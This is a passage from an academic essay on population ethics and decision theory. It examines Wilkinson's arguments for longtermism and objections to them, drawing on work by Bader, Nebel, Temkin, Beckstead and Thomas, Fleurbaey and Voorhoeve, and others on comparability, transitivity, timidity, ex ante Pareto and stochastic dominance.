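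A critic may accept this. But if Great Present isn't better than Great Future, then helping people alive now isn't better than helping future people, and most critics of longtermism believe that it is. Incomparability also affects policies that aren't aimed at the far future. Curing malaria, for example, would eventually lead to an entirely different population. If outcomes with different people can't be compared, then curing malaria doesn't make the world better, even if it benefits everyone now alive.

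A critic can naturally defend the malaria cure by saying that it helps living people and that the future people, though different, will be just as well off as those they replace. This defence treats equally happy strangers as interchangeable, which together with weak impartiality was enough to make Great Future better than Great Present. To praise the cure without accepting that ranking, the critic needs an intermediate rule, and Sakamoto's cycles show that few are available.

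Sakamoto similarly objects that incomplete rankings give each possible person a kind of veto, because an outcome can be better for everyone else and still not count as better if that person exists in only one of the two outcomes. His theorem assumes that we can't compare one person's well-being with another's. Wilkinson's proofs allow such comparisons, so the result doesn't carry over directly, but the narrow view also gives each possible person this veto.

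Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue in *The case for comparability* that the logic of comparative words rules out incomparability. On their account, if two things are each at least as tall as themselves, then one is at least as tall as the other, and "good" works the same way. They think apparent exceptions come from using a word in two senses. For example, asking whether a seminar is at least as long as Fifth Avenue sounds absurd only because "long" refers to time in one case and to distance in the other. If they are right, Same-Number Comparability needs no special defence from population ethics.

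In reply, *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) defends the possibility of incomparability against the arguments that rely on the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. The dispute is open, and some reputable philosophers would support a critic who rejects Same-Number Comparability. But Same-Number Comparability is much weaker than full comparability, and people who believe in incomparability in population ethics usually appeal to differences in population size. Even critical-range views, on which adding a life at certain welfare levels makes the outcome incomparable to the original, can rank any two populations of the same size by their total welfare.

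Bader also holds that outcomes are incomparable only when they contain different numbers of people. His is perhaps the most careful defence of a person-affecting view. He objects that the usual total view treats people as containers for well-being. On that view, happiness matters because it makes the world better, whereas Bader thinks we should want people to be happy because it is good for them. He believes we can still weigh one person's gain against another's loss by asking what is better for the people in an outcome taken together. He considers a judgement impartial if it stays the same whichever person's place we occupy, so he does not think impartiality requires a view from nowhere.

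But Bader sees no way to compare existing with never existing. For one outcome to be better for someone than another, there must be two lives to compare, and a person who never exists has no life. He concludes that we should rank populations of the same size by their total well-being and treat populations of different sizes as incomparable. In the three-person case, Great Present has a total of 1 and Great Future a total of 2, so Bader's view favours Great Future. His view satisfies Anonymity, Same-Person Pareto, transitivity and Same-Number Comparability, and avoids only Wilkinson's first result, because (0, 1, 1, 1) contains one more person than (1, 0, 0).

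The critic could still try to use Bader's view, since almost any real policy changes how many people will live as well as who they are. On that view, the policy that helps the future is then never better than the one that helps the present, but it is never worse either. The verdict also depends to a strange degree on the number of people. Great Future is better than Great Present when it contains two future people, but it is no longer better if we add Hana, who has a great life.

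### When the same people exist either way

The critic's main premise, which Nebel calls the person-affecting restriction, is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Most objections to it involve people who might never exist, and defenders can reply that such cases are puzzling for everyone. Nebel raises a problem in which the same two people exist in every outcome.

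He assumes that some lives are incommensurable in well-being, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. This is one of the uses of the word in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, and it corresponds to "incomparable" as applied to outcomes. The lives of a great philosopher and a great artist might be an example. If they were equally good, giving the philosopher asthma would make her life worse than the artist's. Intuitively, the two lives are too different for asthma to have that effect.

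Nebel then imagines identical twins, Cat and Dana:

| | Cat | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| C | philosopher with asthma | artist with asthma |
| C′ | artist with asthma | philosopher with asthma |
| D | artist without asthma | philosopher without asthma |

D seems better than C. Both outcomes contain a great philosopher and a great artist, and in D neither of them has asthma. But D isn't better for Cat, since an artist's life without asthma is not better than a philosopher's life with it. For the same reason, D isn't better for Dana. So the person-affecting restriction implies that D is not better than C.

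Nebel supports the intuition with an argument very similar to Wilkinson's second proof. C and C′ contain the same lives with the twins swapped. Neither twin is better off than the other in either outcome, so the two outcomes seem equally good. D is better than C′ for both twins, so D is better than C′ and, by transitivity, better than C. The argument needs only very weak versions of Anonymity and Pareto, which apply when the same people exist and nobody is better off than anybody else.

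A defender of the restriction can hardly reject the Pareto step, because it would be bizarre to hold that an improvement must benefit someone but that a benefit to everyone is not an improvement. Nebel thinks the least implausible reply is to reject the exchange of the twins, though this means giving up a very modest form of impartiality. One could also keep the restriction only for cases where different people exist. But its appeal came from the general thought that nothing matters except how people fare, and the twin case suggests that this thought doesn't support the restriction.

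One could also deny that any two lives are incommensurable. In 2019 Nebel thought that some probably were, but in 2022 he and his co-authors argued that nothing is incomparable. If the later paper is right, the problem of the twins disappears, and so does the critic's escape from Wilkinson's third proof. If incomparability is possible, it would be surprising if it never occurred between two kinds of life. A critic can consistently hold that outcomes with different people are incomparable and that lives never are, but would need a reason for treating lives differently from outcomes.

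### Giving up transitivity

All of these arguments use transitivity, and Temkin is the best-known philosopher to have doubted it. One of his examples comes very close to the choice between Great Present and Great Future. Ten billion people live on a planet at level 1,000. They can found a nearby colony of ten billion, which would trade with them and make them better off, or a more hospitable colony further away, which would require sacrifices from them. Here are three possibilities:

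| | People alive now | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near colony | 1,100 | 800 | – |
| Far colony, same settlers | 800 | 1,100 | – |
| Far colony, other settlers | 800 | – | 1,100 |

Temkin thinks many people would call the first two equally good, because the two groups only exchange levels. They would also call the last two equally good, because it doesn't matter which group settles the colony. But they would think the near colony better than the far colony with other settlers, because only the people alive now exist in both outcomes, and they are better off with the near colony. These judgements violate transitivity, so the critic who accepts them could accept every equality in Wilkinson's second proof and still reject its conclusion.

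To explain such patterns, Temkin suggests that the factors relevant to comparing two outcomes may depend on which two we are comparing. If each outcome had a score that depended only on its own features, transitivity would follow, since "higher than" is transitive for numbers. If it matters whether the people in one outcome also exist in the other, there may be no such score. (Some views go further and let the comparison of two outcomes depend on what other options are available.)

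Temkin's verdict on the colonies gives critics of longtermism only limited support. He admits that the narrow person-affecting view behind this verdict is not plausible in non-identity cases, and the choice between Great Present and Great Future is one of them. The verdict may seem acceptable because ten billion people lose 300 each and ten billion others gain 300 each, but critics of longtermism need the same verdict even when the future group is a million times larger.

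Temkin's more general argument against transitivity does not depend on who exists. When he asks audiences to choose between a pain and a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long, nearly everyone prefers the shorter, stronger pain. He then asks them to compare two very long lives, one with fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, the other with sixteen bites a month and no torture. He estimates that well over 95% prefer the extra bite, however long the lives last. But a series of steps, each to a slightly milder and much longer pain, leads from the torture to the extra bite. If every step makes things worse, as people's first answers imply, and "worse" is transitive, then the life with the extra bite is worse than the one with two years of torture.

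For years Temkin held that transitivity is false. He now says this was too strong, and that what he has is a set of impossibility arguments in which transitivity is one premise among several. He compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who keeps letting one drop and then lunging to save it. Total utilitarians would instead give up the judgement about the torture and insist that enough mosquito bites are worse.

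Dorr and colleagues find transitivity far more convincing than the alleged counterexamples. They quote the philosopher Wheeler's observation that if someone invents the word "glof" and tells us that John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. Temkin doesn't think the meaning of a word can settle the matter. In the sense he cares about, "better" means that there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank one outcome above another, and whether the rankings supported by such reasons are transitive is a substantive question.

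If they don't, a good deal of ordinary reasoning fails. Temkin describes a car buyer choosing among seven models. The buyer test-drives two, discards the worse, compares the winner with the next, and after six comparisons has the best car. Without transitivity, a model discarded in the first round might be better than the final winner. Likewise, the critic could not discard a policy for the future just because a policy for the present is better, since a third policy might be better than the latter and worse than the former.

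## Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto and the cost of timidity

A critic who grants that Great Future is better than Great Present can still reject In-Principle Longtermism because the chance of success is so small. Wilkinson gives two arguments against this position. One proceeds by lowering the probability of the good future in small steps, and the other starts from the interests of the future people.

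### Lowering the probability step by step

Suppose Great Future for certain is better than Great Present for certain. We can replace Great Future with a slightly risky prospect in which the same future people all have fantastic lives with probability 99.9% and merely okay lives with probability 0.1%. The people alive now have okay lives either way. If the fantastic lives are good enough, this looks like an improvement. We can then lower the probability of the good future to 99.8% and make that future much better again, and so on. After 999 steps, the probability is 1 in 1,000.

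If every step is an improvement, then by transitivity the last prospect is better than Great Present, so In-Principle Longtermism is true. A critic who accepts the riskless ranking must therefore deny transitivity or deny that one of the steps is an improvement. Denying that a step is an improvement means holding that losing a tenth of a percentage point of probability outweighs any improvement in the future lives, however large. Wilkinson calls this view Timidity and thinks it absurd. If each step instead lowers the probability by one millionth, there are 999,000 steps, and a critic who keeps transitivity must still reject at least one.

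The argument leaves open how much better the future must become at each step. Someone who multiplies well-being by probability needs future lives only just above level 1,000 at the end. A more cautious person might demand a tenfold improvement at each step, and would then need lives at level 10^999.

Wilkinson states Timidity in terms of improvements for everyone in an outcome, but the present people gain nothing in these steps. A critic could reject a step for that reason, but would then have to explain why an enormous gain for some people stops being worth a small risk when others, who lose nothing, don't share in it.

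### Timid, reckless or intransitive

The argument is adapted from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), which starts with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability of about 0.998, and so on. Every exchange multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1%, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

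Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of the value of risky prospects must have at least one of these features:

- **Timidity:** however strictly we define a "slight" drop in probability, there is some payoff and some slight drop in its probability that no finite increase in the payoff can make up for.
- **Recklessness:** for any sure payoff, however good, and any probability, however tiny, there is a finite payoff so large that the tiny chance of it is better than the sure thing.
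- **Intransitivity:** "better than" is not transitive for prospects.

If a theory isn't timid, we can always lower the probability of a prize a little and make up for it with a bigger prize. A finite number of such steps brings the probability as low as we like. If the theory is also transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

The most natural way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. If ten billion extra years of life are close to the best that extra years could be, then extending life further, by any amount, isn't worth an additional risk. We can also be timid without a ceiling, by being extremely averse to risk or by ignoring small probabilities. Ignoring every improbable outcome doesn't work, because any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas therefore formulate a better version, tail discounting,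 which ignores a prospect's best and worst outcomes, up to some threshold probability, except to break ties.

Timid theories have strange consequences. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could redesign it so that a win has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and otherwise saves 999. This is surely better. We could redesign it again so that a win saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the mechanism fails. After a thousand such changes, the raffle gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and a win saves nobody if the mechanism fails. A theory that is timid at this point says that this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000, so it must reject at least one of the changes. Yet each change multiplies the lives saved by ten if the mechanism works, and saves only one fewer in the unlikely case that it fails.

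A ceiling on value also affects ordinary gambles. Imagine a coin toss that brings 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and another that brings 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and the first gamble is better. A ceiling can also favor benefits that are very unlikely to occur. In a utopia with a long and happy history, value is already near its limit, so a benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. It might then be better to choose a gamble that benefits only a few people, and only in the event that historians have been hiding a terrible past, even though all the evidence is against this. Beckstead and Thomas also object that timid theories make our choices depend on what happens in galaxies we can't affect.

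Recklessness is hardly more attractive than timidity. If a theory is reckless, we can design a gamble with a 1/2 chance of one prize, a 1/4 chance of a larger one, a 1/8 chance of a still larger one and so on, making each prize so large that the small chance of winning it is better than getting the previous prize for certain. On such a theory, this gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes, so whatever you win, you should prefer to give it back and play again.

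A reckless theory also tends to rank any chance of an infinite payoff above any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine distant descendants who could build a utopia but spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, because they are never certain that the research will fail. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines a Pascal who maximizes expected utility, with no upper limit on utility. Satan offers him a coin toss every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, and heads, which will almost certainly never come up, means an astronomical number of happy planets. Pascal accepts, although he expects the torture to last a billion years.

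Doubt about which theory is right may not protect us from this. Beckstead and Thomas show that if we deal with moral uncertainty by maximizing expected utility, and respect any preference shared by all the theories we take seriously, then any credence in a reckless theory makes our own preferences reckless. They suggest this may be a reason to deal with moral uncertainty differently. They also think the whole paradox could reasonably make us more confident that "better than" is intransitive, though they don't favour that conclusion.

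### How timid the critic has to be

Most of the alarming cases involve probabilities far below 1 in 1,000, but In-Principle Longtermism doesn't involve such small ones. Someone who accepts every step down to 1 in 1,000 and then refuses to go on to one in a billion is timid but still accepts In-Principle Longtermism. If a tail discounter sets the threshold at 1 in 100,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a good enough future can still outweigh a sure gain. The threshold would help the critic only if it were at least 1 in 1,000, and few patients would ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a routine operation.

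A ceiling on value isn't enough for the critic either. Suppose no future could be more than 100 units better than an okay one. A 1 in 1,000 chance of coming close to that limit has an expected value of almost 0.1 units. If a slightly nicer lunch for everyone now alive is worth 0.01 units, the gamble is better, and one such case is enough to make In-Principle Longtermism true. So a critic who accepts transitivity and the riskless ranking has to be more timid than the usual timid theories and hold that even the most trivial sure benefit to the present outweighs a 1 in 1,000 chance of the best possible future.

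The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks we don't have to choose among the three features. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, he argues that when formal decision theory leads to paradox, we can put it aside without being irrational, as people have done for most of history. This is a sensible reaction to a ticket for 10^50,000 years of life. It is less useful to a critic of longtermism, since people weigh 1 in 1,000 chances all the time, and the values needn't be huge when the sure gain is as small as a nicer lunch.

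### The future people's own interests

The second argument, which needs no long series of steps, extends Same-Person Pareto to prospects, using what is better for each person "ex ante", or in advance. Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto applies when the same people exist whatever happens. One prospect is then at least as good overall as another if it is at least as good in advance for each person, and better overall if it is also better in advance for at least one of them.

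To use the principle, we need to know what makes an option better for a person in advance. According to Personal Expectationalism, an option is better for a person in advance if it gives them higher expected well-being. Suppose that in the case of Priya, Gus and Gita, a fantastic life is at level 2,000, with okay and great lives at 0 and 1 as before.

| | Priya | Gus | Gita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Future, for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
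| Gamble, if it succeeds (1 in 1,000) | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Gamble, if it fails (999 in 1,000) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected well-being in the gamble | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The gamble makes no difference to Priya, and it doubles the expected well-being of Gus and Gita. The same three people exist in every case, so the gamble is better than Great Future. This would hold at any level above 1,000; at exactly 1,000, the gamble would be as good for Gus and Gita as the certain great life. If Great Future is also better than Great Present, then by transitivity the gamble is better than Great Present.

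Wilkinson thinks that critics who care only about what is good for people can hardly deny Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto, because accepting it only means agreeing with people when none of them has a reason to object.

The argument has a gap, though. In-Principle Longtermism, as Wilkinson defines it, requires that different future people exist depending on whether the attempt to improve the future succeeds. In the gamble, Gus and Gita exist either way, as Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto requires. If Anonymity is true, we could replace them in the case of success with two equally fortunate strangers without changing how good that outcome is. But someone might accept the riskless ranking on the basis of comparability and still reject Anonymity. The step-by-step argument doesn't have this problem, because it works regardless of who lives in the bad outcome.

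### How good a life can be

Gus might well prefer a great life for certain to a 99.9% chance of an okay one. Wilkinson admits that Personal Expectationalism is easier to deny than the Pareto principle. But moderate caution only means that the fantastic life has to be better. It must be above level 1,000,000 if the value of a prospect to Gus depends on the square root of his well-being, and above about 10^301 if it depends on the logarithm of one plus his well-being.

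Wilkinson therefore replaces Personal Expectationalism with the denial of Personal Timidity, the view that, for some person, a tiny drop in the probability of a good life can outweigh any finite improvement in that life. If that view is false, we can apply the 999 steps to Gus's own life and arrive at a gamble that is better for him than a guaranteed great life.

Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, defends a principle of prudence that is compatible with Wilkinson's position, though it may seem to imply the opposite. For any excellent level of well-being, there is some probability so small that a slight but certain improvement to a mediocre life is better than that chance of reaching the excellent level. Francis considers this beyond serious doubt. The two positions are compatible because Francis makes the probability small enough for a given prize, while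 Wilkinson makes the prize large enough for a fixed probability of 1 in 1,000.

They could conflict if there is a limit to how good a life can be. If a great life has ten more happy years than an okay one, and each happy year adds the same value, then a life above level 1,000 would need more than 10,000 extra happy years. Bernard Williams argued that there is a limit to the value of additional years, though Beckstead and Thomas doubt it.

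Even if such a limit exists, it may not help the critic, because "great" and "okay" can be any two levels. The riskless arguments work just as well if a great life is an okay life plus one nicer lunch. A fantastic life then needs to be better than an okay life by only a little more than 1,000 nicer lunches, and plenty of real lives are that good. This is enough for In-Principle Longtermism, but the sacrifice is only a nicer lunch. If lives can't get much better than what we ordinarily call great, the argument gives nobody a reason to give up such a life for a 1 in 1,000 chance of improving the future.

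Lives without any limit would also cause trouble for the Pareto principle itself. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, compares two prospects for Ann and Bob, who exist whatever happens:

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prospect: both get | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Second prospect: one gets 2, the other gets | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
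| Total | 6 | 10 | 18 | … |

In the second prospect, a fair coin decides which of them gets 2. In both prospects, each person has a 1/2 chance of 2, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on, so the prospects are equally good by Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto. But the total in the second is always higher by 2, so it is better on the total view. Goodsell mentions a finite limit on how good or bad a life can be as one way to avoid this conflict. One could also restrict the principle to prospects with finitely many outcomes, and the restricted principle would still be enough for Wilkinson's gamble.

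A ceiling on the value of the whole world conflicts with the principle in a different way. Suppose 2,000 people can either all live at level 1 for certain, or take a gamble with a 1/2 chance that they all live at level 3 and otherwise all live at level 0. The gamble is better in advance for each of them, since its expected level is 1.5. But if total well-being above 1,000 adds nothing to the value of the world, the certain option is worth 1,000 and the gamble only 500 on average. Kosonen argues that additive theories with a ceiling generally conflict with ex ante Pareto in this way, and that ignoring small probabilities also violates it. So for anyone who adds up well-being, the usual ways of being timid also conflict with the principle behind the second argument.

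### When a gamble is better for everyone but ends badly for someone

Many egalitarians and prioritarians reject ex ante Pareto for reasons unrelated to the far future. *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012) describes two children, Adam and Bill, who will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She has two medicines to choose from, and both children would get the same one. Full sight has a utility of 1, a considerable impairment 0.8, and a severe impairment 0.65.

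| | Adam, heads | Bill, heads | Adam, tails | Bill, tails | Expected utility for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian medicine | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.825 |

The risky medicine gives each child better prospects. But suppose Teresa cares enough about the worse off that, under certainty, she would prefer 0.8 for each child to 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. She knows that the risky medicine will produce that inequality, but not which child will be worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that she should choose the egalitarian medicine, because she would choose it with full information, however the coin landed. They take an ex post approach, which evaluates each possible outcome as a whole before considering how likely it is. An ex ante approach first works out each person's prospects and then combines them.

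The dispute has practical consequences. In 2009 a US expert panel recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because the expected costs slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think such a panel should also consider the women with undiagnosed cancer, who end up among the worst off.

Ex ante Pareto is also a stronger principle than it looks. The philosopher Pietro Cibinel notes that, under weak assumptions, anyone who accepts it must rank policies by a sum of individual utilities if they also think that a prospect is better when it turns out better in every possible state of the world. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey finds it the most disturbing feature of utilitarianism that such a sum doesn't depend on how equally people share the utility. So people who distrust utilitarianism have some reason to distrust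 ex ante Pareto.

Another objection is that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that the principle gives inconsistent results unless we restrict which descriptions we use. Described by name, Adam and Bill each have an expected utility of 0.825 with the risky medicine. But "the child who will end up worse off" has a utility of 0.65, so under that description the medicine isn't better for everyone.

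These objections have little force against Wilkinson's gamble, in which Gus and Gita win or lose together. Their prospects are the same, so it doesn't matter which of them a description picks out. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that their argument has no force when everyone's fortunes are perfectly correlated, because full information would not always favour the same option. Here too, we would choose the gamble if we knew it would succeed and Great Future if we knew it would fail.

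An egalitarian might still object that success leaves Priya much worse off than the other two, although it does not harm her. A prioritarian who values well-being at its square root would reject the gamble when fantastic lives have a well-being of 2,000, but would accept it if they had more than 1,000,000.

### People who might never exist

Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto does not apply when who exists depends on how things turn out, as it does with extinction risk. Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%, and Gus will exist if and only if humanity survives. His chance of existing rises from 98% to 99%. Saying that this is better for him requires comparing existing with never existing, which many defenders of person-affecting views think is impossible.

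Gustafsson and Spears (2023), in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, avoid such comparisons. They argue that people who exist in only some outcomes have no well-defined expected well-being, because they have no level of well-being in the others. They therefore propose a Pareto principle that allows for such people only if the choice doesn't affect them. In their example, a coin toss decides whether Ann exists:

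| | Ann, heads | Bob, heads | Ann, tails | Bob, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | 1 | 1 | – | 7 |
| Prospect B | 1 | 9 | – | 1 |

The choice doesn't affect Ann, and Bob is better off with B, which gives him an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1. But the expected average well-being is 4 in A and only 3 in B, so someone who maximizes it will choose A, against the interests of the only person affected. This is a good objection to that form of the average view, but it doesn't show that the principle applies to extinction, because a policy that reduces extinction risk mainly affects people who might never exist.

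We could instead ask how well off people can expect to be if they exist. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, give some weight to this measure when a choice affects who will exist but not how many people will. By this measure, though, cutting the risk of extinction doesn't benefit Gus, because it makes his existence more likely without making his life any better.

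Suppose instead that a greater chance of a good life is better for a possible person. Reducing extinction risk would then benefit Gus, but Francis sets out an argument of Nebel's that this view can lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people having excellent lives seems exactly as good as a lottery among a thousand groups of ten billion possible people, in which only the winning group exists and its members have equally excellent lives. Each possible person in the lottery has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an excellent life and otherwise never exists. If the certainty of a life barely worth living is better for each of them than that chance, then ex ante Pareto implies that ten trillion such lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. Francis shows that a similar argument works without assuming that extra chances of existence benefit anyone, and concludes that opponents of the Repugnant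 Conclusion should reject ex ante Pareto for possible people.

Wilkinson avoids this result by applying the principle only when the same people exist whatever happens. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer survival to extinction, or Great Future to Great Present. It helps only someone who already accepts the riskless ranking, and only in comparing Great Future with a gamble that involves the same people.

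## Stochastic Dominance and the irrelevance of unaffected lives

Both arguments for the gamble assume that Great Future is better than Great Present when no risk is involved, which a critic may deny. In another result, Wilkinson derives In-Principle Longtermism without this premise, from Anonymity and three principles that have no obvious connection with the far future: Stochastic Dominance, Prospect Separability and Solipsist's Pareto.

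### Better chances at every level

Under Stochastic Dominance, prospect X is at least as good as prospect Y if, for every possible outcome, X is at least as likely as Y to turn out at least that good. If X is also more likely than Y to reach some level of goodness, X is better.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) compares two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. One pays $1 on heads and the other pays $2 on tails. The $2 ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, because it then pays nothing. But it stochastically dominates the $1 ticket, because both give a 1/2 chance of at least $1 and only the $2 ticket gives any chance of $2. To prefer the $1 ticket, you would have to care whether your money comes with heads or with tails.

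Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, count Stochastic Dominance among the most widely accepted principles in decision theory. One reason is that it is compatible with a wide range of attitudes to risk. By itself, it doesn't even require us to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. Expected utility theory satisfies it, and so do the best-known alternatives that give extra weight to bad outcomes. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, argues that the usual formulation goes wrong when some values are incommensurable or infinite. Wilkinson uses the usual formulation, but his proof compares prospects whose outcomes all lie on a single scale, so it should still work with the corrected one.

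### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

On the average view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Suppose ten people live at welfare level 4. Adding a child at level 5 raises the average to about 4.1. But if ninety Egyptians once lived at level 8, the average over all of history is 7.6, and adding the same child lowers it. Parfit and McMahan found it absurd that a couple would have to study Egyptology before deciding whether to have children.

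Prospect Separability rules out this kind of dependence. For any prospects X and Y, and any prospect Z that is probabilistically independent of both, X is at least as good as Y if and only if X together with Z is at least as good as Y together with Z. Wilkinson lets us suppose that our choice cannot affect the events in Z because they are in the distant past or too far away.

According to Solipsist's Pareto, if the same person is the only one who exists in each of two outcomes, then one outcome is at least as good as the other if and only if that person is at least as well off in it. Hardly anyone who cares about well-being would deny this.

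### Adding up lives

Together with Anonymity, these two principles already imply that Great Future is better than Great Present. By Anonymity, we can let the same three people live in both outcomes without changing how good either is:

| | Priya | Frank | Flora |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as Great Present | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| As good as Great Future | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Priya and Frank are equally well off in both outcomes, so Prospect Separability lets us leave them out. That leaves only Flora, who has an okay life in one outcome and a great life in the other. Solipsist's Pareto implies that the outcome where she has a great life is better.

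Wilkinson takes a much more general result from Teruji Thomas, Beckstead's co-author on the paradox of tiny probabilities. It shows that the value of an outcome must be a sum of the values of the lives in it. The proof builds up a kind of arithmetic:

- **Addition.** To add two outcomes, we combine them into one that contains all the lives in both. Anonymity and Prospect Separability ensure that the order doesn't matter, and that replacing an outcome with an equally good one doesn't change how good the combination is.
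- **Subtraction.** By Prospect Separability, whatever we add to both sides of a comparison cancels out. We can therefore compare differences: A exceeds B by at least as much as C exceeds D if and only if A plus D is at least as good as B plus C.
- **Values.** Once we can add, subtract and rank outcomes in this way, we can assign values to them so that the value of a combination is the sum of the values of its parts. Any population is a combination of one-person outcomes, so its value is the sum of the values of its lives. By Solipsist's Pareto, a better life has a higher value.

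So addition is a conclusion here, not an assumption. The conclusion is weaker than the total view. It doesn't require the value of a life to be proportional to its well-being, so prioritarians can accept it, and it allows some lives to be infinitely more valuable than others. The proof also leaves open whether adding a good life makes an outcome better, which matters once futures differ in population size. Wilkinson doesn't list transitivity among the premises, but the proof assumes it, so someone who follows Temkin could still object.

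### Noise that favours the gamble

Additivity ranks outcomes when no risk is involved, but it implies nothing about how to rank risky options. Someone could add up the value of every life and still refuse to give up a sure gain for a small chance of a much larger total. To rule this out, Wilkinson combines separability with Stochastic Dominance.

A 1 in 10 chance of 20 units of value has a higher expected value than 1 unit for certain (2 units against 1). Neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the sure option is more likely to yield at least 1 unit and the gamble is more likely to yield at least 20.

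Now suppose that events in distant galaxies add or subtract some unknown amount of value *a*, whichever option we choose, and that *a* follows a Laplace distribution, with probability density 1/(2*s*) × e^(−|*a*|/*s*). The density peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides, and *s* sets how widely it spreads. The table gives the chance that the total, including this background value, reaches various levels.

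| Total of at least | Sure unit, *s* = 100 | Gamble, *s* = 100 | Sure unit, *s* = 5 | Gamble, *s* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 55.2% | 55.6% | 94.5% | 93.9% |
| 0 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 59.1% | 54.9% |
| 20 | 41.3% | 41.8% | 1.1% | 5.8% |

The gamble dominates at *s* = 100 because it has the better chance at every level, including those not in the table, but it doesn't dominate at *s* = 5.

To see why, suppose we pick any level of total value. The sure unit makes the difference between reaching it and missing it only if the background falls short by no more than 1. Winning the gamble makes the difference if the background falls short by up to 20, but we win only one time in ten. If the background is about equally likely to fall anywhere in that 20-unit stretch, the gamble is about twice as likely as the sure unit to make the difference. At *s* = 100 the density is flat enough for this argument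 to hold. At *s* = 5 it changes by a factor of about 55 over 20 units, so in the lower tail most of the probability in the stretch lies just below the chosen level, where a single unit often suffices.

The lower tail therefore decides the matter. For any level *t* below zero, the gamble's chance of reaching it exceeds that of the sure unit by

½ × e^(*t*/*s*) × (e^(−1/*s*) − 0.9 − 0.1 × e^(−20/*s*)).

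Only the last bracket can be negative, and it doesn't depend on *t*. It is about −0.083 at *s* = 5 and 0.008 at *s* = 100. It becomes positive at an *s* of about 11.7, and the gamble dominates from there on.

Stochastic Dominance implies that the gamble plus the wide background is better than the sure unit plus the same background. Prospect Separability then implies that the gamble is also better than the sure unit without the background. The argument only requires that such a background is possible, so the distant galaxies needn't exist.

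The example is one case of a general theorem. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) prove that if two gambles have finite expected values and one is higher, some independent background makes the gamble with the higher value dominate the other. No background can make the gamble with the lower value dominate. Ordinary bets don't require an enormous background. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, a standard deviation of about $3,500 is enough, which is small compared with the uncertainty many people face about jobs or house prices.

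Wilkinson applies the method to a case with at least 1,001 future people for each present person. If there are *m* present people and one unit is the extra value of a great life over an okay one, Great Present is *m* units better than an outcome in which everyone has an okay life. The Future prospect gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that the future people all have great lives. That outcome is worth at least 1,001*m* units, so the prospect's expected value is at least 1.001*m*. Wilkinson shows that Future dominates Great Present when the background has an *s* above 1,000,000*m*. The background has to be this wide only because the two expected values are so close. With 2,000 future people per present person, an *s* of about 1,300*m* would be enough.

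The great lives that follow success can belong to entirely different people, because Anonymity is one of the premises. This argument therefore avoids the gap in the argument from Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto, which required the same people to exist whatever happened. It does assume that the background can take any value, however good or bad, including fractions of a unit. Critics of longtermism are unlikely to object to that, since their disagreement isn't about which distant galaxies are possible.

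### Rejecting separability

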